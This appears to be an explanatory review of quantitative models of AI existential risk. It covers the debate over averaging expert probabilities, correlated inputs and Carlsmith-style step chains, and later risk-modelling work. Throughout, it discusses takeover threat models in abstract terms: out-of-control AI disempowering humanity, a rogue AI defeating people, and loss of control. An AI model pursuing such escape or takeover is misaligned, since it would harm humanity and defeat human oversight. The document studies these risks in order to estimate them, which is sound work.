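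Ord also gave an example that goes the other way. Two experts put an institution's yearly chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%, and you want to know how long it will last. The arithmetic mean of their estimates implies about 20 years, and the geometric mean implies 100. Applying the same lesson as in the Fermi case, he preferred to work out the lifespan under each estimate, 10 years and 1,000 years, and average those to get 505 years.

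No average is right for every set of forecasts. In another of Ord's examples, someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately tells you that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say that if they held the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win, but any average of their two forecasts is 50%.

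Sevilla accepted much of this. He came to recommend the arithmetic mean when the numbers come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Froolow treated each of the 5,000 simulation runs as a possible world, and we live in only one world, so under Sevilla's rule the arithmetic mean is the right average for the runs.

Another commenter thought that Froolow's survey data resembled forecasts more than objective chances, so a geometric mean was a reasonable default, and Froolow agreed. But the forecasts came from 42 people, and most of the 5,000 runs are combinations of answers that none of them gave. Pooling their forecasts by the geometric mean of odds gives 23.2% if you use their direct estimates of the overall risk, 18.7% if you pool the answers for each step and then multiply, and about 2.3% if you multiply each person's six answers and then pool the results. Because the same rule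 gives such different results for the same people, it can't settle whether 1.6% is the right figure.

### Is the distribution what matters?

Froolow didn't defend the 1.6% very hard. They told Rheingans-Yoo that their preference for the geometric mean was weak and that they weren't sure there was a principled reason for it here. Their main reply was that any single average throws away information, and that the distribution was the valuable part of the essay. For example, people have 1.97 legs on average, but trousers cut to match that average would fit nobody.

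Some commenters objected that a distribution over probabilities reduces to a single probability. If you think there is a 40% chance that a candidate has a 70% chance of re-election, and a 60% chance that the figure is 45%, then you think the candidate has a 55% chance. Froolow answered with the example of buying a house in a neighbourhood where faulty wiring gives houses a 10% chance of catching fire each year, so you pay for expensive insurance. Then a builder tells you that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% yearly risk, and all the others have 1%. Your house's risk was always either 50% or 1%. It is worth finding out who did the wiring, because you should replace it or sell the house if Smith did it, and you can save money on insurance if someone else did.

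This is a good argument for finding out who wired your house, and it shows that a distribution over risks can be meaningful, but it doesn't support using the geometric mean. Until you know who did the wiring, your risk of a fire is 10%. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. The geometric mean of odds across all the houses is then about 2.3%, and an insurer that based its premiums on that figure would collect less than a quarter of what it paid out.

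The house also differs from the survey in that somebody can look up a fact that determines its risk. One commenter imagined two survey respondents who both answer 50%. The first is certain that the risk is 50%, perhaps because everything depends on a coin flip in 2040. The second thinks that making AI safe is either very easy or very hard, so the risk is either 1% or 99%, with even chances. A survey of people like the first would produce the same distribution as a survey of people like the second, although only the second group believes in low-risk and high-risk worlds. Froolow's chart shows how much people disagree, which isn't the same as how the danger varies between possible worlds.

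Rheingans-Yoo made a related point about drawing a ball that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. You can describe the draw as first picking an urn and then picking a ball from it. Many different sets of urns give the same 10% chance. The last column below adds the geometric mean of odds for each set.

| Chance of each urn and its risk | Overall risk | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 9.9%, 50% chance of 10.1% | 10% | 10.0% |
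| 50% chance of 1%, 50% chance of 19% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 90% chance of 0.1%, 10% chance of 99.1% | 10% | 0.3% |

The chance of drawing a dangerous ball is the same in every row, but the geometric mean falls by a factor of about 30.

Rheingans-Yoo was interested in what people can do about the risk. The last row, where the urn nearly settles the outcome, is where they can do the most good if they can influence which urn comes up. If they can't, precautions can only affect the second stage and do little good in that row. Suppose a quarter of experts think aligning AI will be easy and the rest think it will be nearly impossible. This disagreement might reflect an unknown fact about the technology that nobody can change, or the difficulty might depend on whether only well-funded developers with safety teams can build AGI, which policy could affect. The survey doesn't distinguish between these possibilities,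 so its split into safe and dangerous worlds is a weak basis for choosing a strategy.

Health economists base decisions on the arithmetic mean, so they would have reported the 9.65%. That rule is just as suitable for AI risk, because the expected benefit of a precaution that prevents a catastrophe is the mean probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the harm.

The spread still helps in deciding whether to do more research first. In the two-step example, suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 units and a precaution costing 2 units would prevent it. At the mean risk of 3.24%, the precaution saves 3.24 units on average, for a net gain of 1.24. At the geometric mean of 1%, it would appear to save only about 1 unit, less than its price. Someone who could learn the true risk beforehand would pay for the precaution only in the 10.89% case, gaining 8.89 units a quarter of the time, or about 2.22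 on average. Learning the true risk is therefore worth about 0.98 units (2.22 minus 1.24), nearly half the price of the precaution. If both steps were known to have an 18% probability, the mean risk would be the same but the research would be worth nothing.

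## What if the steps are linked, or not all of them are needed?

Froolow's 1.6% and 9.65% both come from runs that drew the answer to each step separately, usually from several different people. One commenter used two invented experts to show how much this can matter. Aida puts each of the six steps at 10%, so her overall risk is one in a million. Bjorn puts each step at 99%, so his is about 94%.

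| Way of combining Aida and Bjorn | Risk |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of their final answers | 47% |
| Arithmetic mean at each step, then multiply | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds of their final answers | 0.4% |

A simulation that picks Aida or Bjorn at random for each step has 64 possible combinations, and 62 of them match neither expert. The most common kind takes three answers from each and gives a risk of about 0.1%. Only one combination in 64 is Bjorn's own view, although Bjorn is half of the panel.

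The commenter thought such a consistent disagreement would probably come from different views of the world. Mixing the answers assumes that each expert happens to be right about a few steps. It also ignores that if Bjorn turned out to be wrong about the first step, you should trust him less on the other five.

It's fine for the steps themselves to depend on each other, because each probability in the Carlsmith model already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The trouble comes when errors in the probabilities go together. For two uncertain probabilities x and y, the mean of the product is

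E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where the covariance, cov(x, y), is positive if x tends to be high when y is high. In Froolow's two-step example, where each step is either 3% or 33%, independent steps give a mean risk of 3.24%. If both steps are always high together or low together, the mean is 5.49%. If one is always high when the other is low, it is 0.99%.

### Do the survey answers move together?

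Froolow called this "unquestionably the strongest argument" against using the method on AI risk. The essay had already warned about it, giving the example that AGI might arrive through copying human brains, which could also make alignment easy. But Froolow knew of no strong theoretical case that particular steps were closely linked, and replied with a table of correlations between the survey answers. More of the answers were correlated than chance would produce, mostly with answers about the alignment step. Froolow thought the correlations were too weak to change the conclusion, and the commenter found the table reassuring.

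Froolow's other figures are less reassuring. Ten of the 42 respondents gave all 19 of the answers below 10%: five gave one, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. If those answers had fallen at random among the respondents, you would expect about 0.3 people to have three or more of them, but three people did. Mixing the answers also spreads the low ones more widely, so at least 37% of mixed runs would contain an answer below 10%, compared with the 24% of respondents who gave one.

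Froolow tried a more direct test that another commenter suggested. If people's answers to the six questions are unrelated, multiplying each person's own six answers should give about the same distribution as multiplying answers mixed from different people.

| Average | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.65% | 17.3% |

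Froolow estimated that ignoring the links might be lowering the result by about 50%, and didn't consider this a showstopper when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. It matters more for the arithmetic mean, which is the one to use for decisions. Keeping people's answers together moves that mean from well below the Future Fund's 15% to slightly above it, so the survey no longer gives the fund a reason to lower its estimate. (Some of the gap may come from missing survey answers.)

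The geometric mean changes less because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the average of that sum stays the same however you shuffle the answers between people. This is exactly true for a geometric mean of probabilities and nearly true for odds when most of the products are small. We therefore can't infer much about how strong the links are from the small change from 1.6% to 2.3%.

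The same commenter asked whether the links were worth keeping. Someone might give low answers throughout because they are optimistic by temperament, and mixing different people's answers would dilute that bias. Or they might expect AI to develop slowly, which is a real reason to think several steps will go well. There is no way to tell from the survey which explanation applies. Keeping each person's answers together seems the better default, since it at least uses combinations that somebody believed.

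A few extreme answers also have a large effect. When a commenter asked about outliers, Froolow dropped the top and bottom 10% of answers at each step, or about four people's answers at each end. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, because low answers change a product much more than high ones do.

Low-risk runs were still more common than high-risk ones, but far fewer runs had a tiny risk. Froolow said they had completely overlooked this limitation. They also doubted that anyone knew enough to discard the extreme answers. They pointed out that even after a clinical trial, a cancer drug can look 50% better than its rivals while the confidence interval still includes no benefit. This is a good argument for wide ranges, but it doesn't show that the lowest few answers in a small survey put the ends of those ranges in the right place.

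### The textbook remedy

Health economists have a standard way to handle linked inputs, the Cholesky decomposition. Froolow had named this method a few months earlier when discussing the GiveWell model, and had called correlation "basically a solved problem" in the field.

The modeller starts with a matrix Σ, which lists the variance of every input and the covariance of every pair. The decomposition finds a matrix L, with only zeros above its diagonal, such that L multiplied by its own transpose gives Σ. Multiplying a set of independent random draws by L turns them into draws with the right correlations. For two inputs with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, this comes down to

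- x₁ = z₁
- x₂ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The second input takes part of its value from the first and the rest from fresh randomness.

The modeller can apply this to probabilities by treating x₁ and x₂ as shifts in the log odds. Suppose two steps each have a middle value of 60%, and their log odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6. Then x₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, and each probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(0.405 + 1.5x)). The table shows two mirror-image draws, with and without the correlation.

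| z₁ and z₂ | Step 1 | Step 2, unlinked | Step 2, linked | Product, unlinked | Product, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 and 0.5 | 14% | 76% | 41% | 10% | 6% |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 93% | 41% | 76% | 39% | 71% |

The link makes the low product lower and the high product much higher, so their average rises from about 25% to 38%.

Froolow did not use this method on the AI survey. They had tried replacing single answers with distributions, and concluded that the problem was fixable but needed a better statistician. A Cholesky decomposition normally requires a fitted distribution for each input, and Froolow's attempts to fit beta distributions had failed. Drawing one respondent at a time and using all six of their answers would have preserved the links without fitting, though it would give at most 42 different results.

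*Economic Evaluation Results Are Substantially Affected by Parameter Input Correlation* warns that health economists, too, often overlook correlation in PSA and so may misjudge how uncertain their results are.

### Does everything have to go wrong?

Even with the links included, Froolow's calculation assumes that a catastrophe needs all six steps. Several commenters thought this structure was bound to give low answers. One drew six random numbers between 10% and 90% and multiplied them, repeating this thousands of times. The average product of such numbers is about 1.6%, even though they contain no information about AI. Another suspected that some respondents would lower the product by giving answers near 50% because anything else felt overconfident, or by forgetting to assume that the earlier steps had happened.

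A third commenter doubted that every step was necessary. People might build dangerous AI without strong incentives, because it is scientifically interesting. And even if aligning AI is easy in principle, somebody may try a different approach out of curiosity or because of a bad idea. If these steps are not necessary, a low probability for one of them should not by itself make the overall risk low.

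Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, had already argued the reverse. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), he wrote that catastrophe is the default and that many things have to go right to avoid it. In his view, the world needs a workable plan for using early AGI safely and a leading developer with enough time to carry it out. Researchers also have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the developer has to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure and avoid leaking the technology. Soares put the chance of ruin above 90%.

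Soares's list of conditions for survival has the same weakness in reverse. He acknowledged that the conditions are correlated, since a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. But he thought humanity's general competence was too low for this to help much. A forum user called titotal also objected that the list relies on the unstated assumption that a rogue AI would defeat humanity, which is close to the fifth step of Froolow's chain.

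*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which presents a 2023 interactive model based on Carlsmith's report, points out that Froolow's sampling has the opposite effect if the steps lead to survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if two things go right, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 3% or 33%. Three of the four combinations give a chance of survival below 1%. Someone using Froolow's reasoning would conclude that we probably live in a doomed world, even though the same numbers made the world look safe when they were the chances of steps towards catastrophe. As before, sampling leaves the mean unchanged.

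Froolow replied that a good model multiplies probabilities where several things must all happen and adds them where there are separate routes. They said critics who thought there were more routes to catastrophe should publish a model with numbers. Froolow's search had found only Carlsmith's structure, and they considered Soares's post a strong philosophical argument but not yet a model. They also said a model with more routes could even give a lower estimate of the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe, for example if it made deliberate misuse easier.

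It's reasonable to ask critics for numbers, but the lack of a published rival is weak evidence that Carlsmith's structure is right, because people who see many routes to disaster may be less inclined to write down a chain of steps. One commenter suggested building several models, surveying people on how plausible each one is, and averaging the results using those ratings as weights, much as NICE allows for rival structures. Even a small weight on a pessimistic model can raise the average a lot. Giving Soares's 90% a weight of one in ten and Froolow's 9.65% the rest produces 17.7%, though the two figures answer slightly different questions.

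Froolow also pointed to the run that shortened the chain to four steps by merging deployment with gaining access to powerful resources, and disempowerment with existential catastrophe. Extremely low results, around one in a million, disappeared because there were fewer chances to draw a low answer, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. Froolow took this as evidence that neither the exact structure nor some correlation between steps mattered much.

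This test is weaker than it looks. Merging two steps still multiplies the answers to both, but takes both answers from the same person, which should barely affect the geometric mean, for the reason given earlier. The run also keeps the assumption that every step must go wrong, so it doesn't address the objection that a catastrophe could happen without one of them.

Froolow admitted that the chain has a larger structural problem because it covers only one AGI. If people contain the first dangerous system, they may have to contain the next one too. Ten systems, each with an independent 2% risk, would together carry a risk of about 18%.

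### A race against alignment

Froolow returned to the question of model structure in 2023 with *The Race to the End of Humanity*. Carlsmith's chain is used to estimate the probability that AI ever reaches the point of catastrophe. Froolow argued that it matters what happens first, because an AI can't destroy humanity if a nuclear war has already done so, or if researchers have already made AI safe.

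The new model is a race between three outcomes: an out-of-control AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, and some other disaster, including one that people deliberately use AI to cause. Each outcome has its own steps, and each step has a probability and a duration. Froolow fixed the probabilities of the AI steps at their average survey values, drew the durations at random from the survey answers, then ran the model thousands of times and counted how often each outcome came first.

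Sampling the dates can change the answer here, unlike sampling the probabilities in the original chain. Suppose an AI catastrophe, if one is coming, is equally likely to arrive in 2045 or 2065, and a solution to alignment is equally likely to arrive in 2050 or 2070. Using the average dates, 2055 for the catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, the catastrophe comes first. But in one of the four equally likely combinations, alignment is solved in 2050 and prevents a catastrophe in 2065, which removes a quarter of the risk.

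The survey's median dates were about as close as those in this example. They were 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe, depending on how Froolow asked, and 2060 for alignment. About 20% of respondents expected alignment strictly before catastrophe. Allowing for the spread of dates cut the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. Froolow noted that a higher risk of other disasters, such as nuclear war, offset some of this reduction, so humanity's overall prospects improved by less.

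The risk also fell when AGI arrived later, because researchers had longer to solve alignment. Moving its arrival from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Froolow calculated that each year of delay gave an extra 0.1% chance of a good future, but did not trust the model enough to rely on that figure.

The starting point of 9.8% is an arithmetic mean, close to the 9.74% from multiplying the average survey answers. It does not depend on the 1.6% figure. Froolow used fixed probabilities so that readers could see that the structure caused the change, and said that sampling them would have made no difference. Critics had made the same point about the first essay.

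Froolow did not claim to have built a better model than Carlsmith's for every purpose, and listed several weaknesses:

- Researchers solve alignment in a single step, after which the risk from out-of-control AI falls to zero. In practice, progress may come in stages.
- Time is the only thing that limits alignment research, when money or expertise might matter more.
- Nobody knows how governments will respond, and the more specific model could be "simple, compelling and wrong".
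- The model is much more complicated than Carlsmith's, and Froolow had forced it into a structure poorly suited to events that unfold over time.

Froolow drew the dates separately, so a run could combine one person's early date for catastrophe with another person's early date for alignment, even if nobody expected both. Some respondents may also have already allowed for alignment arriving in time when they gave their probabilities. If so, comparing the dates counts that possibility twice.

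### What later models do

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which presents the 2023 interactive model, draws directly on Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, citing it and describing its own method as similar. The model comes from Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), a project that Froolow had hoped would settle the structural questions. It fits a distribution to the answers that Carlsmith's reviewers gave for each step. When the starting estimate is Carlsmith's own 5%, increasing the uncertainty lowers the median risk to about 0.75% but leaves the mean almost unchanged, and the article calls the apparent fall in risk "only an illusion".

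The MTAIR model still draws its inputs independently, though the article says they are probably correlated. It lets users give some weight to broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe have failed. The article leaves a full rival model, in which many things must go right, for later work.

More recent modellers have mostly moved away from a single chain for all AI risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe an approach developed at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, that uses a separate model for each scenario, such as a particular kind of criminal using AI to attack a particular kind of target. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage. Experts estimate these quantities individually, then revise their answers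 after a group discussion. For each quantity, they give a best guess, a range, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. The modellers fit distributions to these answers and run Monte Carlo simulations, which use repeated random sampling, as in PSA.

Murray and colleagues try to avoid steps whose outcome would change the path of the rest of the attack. They also warn about a version of the Aida and Bjorn problem: when experts estimate narrow steps, each may have a different mechanism in mind, so their combined answers may not describe any coherent scenario. Asking about a broader step reduces this danger but reveals less about what drives the risk. They mention neither Froolow nor Carlsmith in their review of related work, and they credit their use of Monte Carlo simulation to finance and nuclear power.

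Modelers can also represent links explicitly. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), represents the risk without AI as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on the events that feed into it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists Bayesian networks and copulas as options. The commenter who invented Aida and Bjorn had suggested using a copula, which joins separate distributions with a chosen pattern of dependence.

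Modellers still disagree about whether to multiply factors together. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies scores for several factors to measure how close an AI system is to conditions in which people could lose control of it. The result is a score, not a probability of catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that multiplying everything would hide differences between mechanisms. It separates outcomes that follow a sudden catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual loss of human power, and allows one process to speed up the other. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) criticises "linear" models that treat safety as a series of protective layers. He argues that, for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first appears.

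Evidence is still scarce, even with better software. Murray and colleagues could test their method on cyberattacks because past attacks are on record. They secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. Nobody has comparable records of AI takeovers to check an estimate against. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) questioned whether formal expert elicitation would work for knowledge this new and technical. Some wanted to find out whether language models could stand in for the experts, because few people understand both AI development and the risks.
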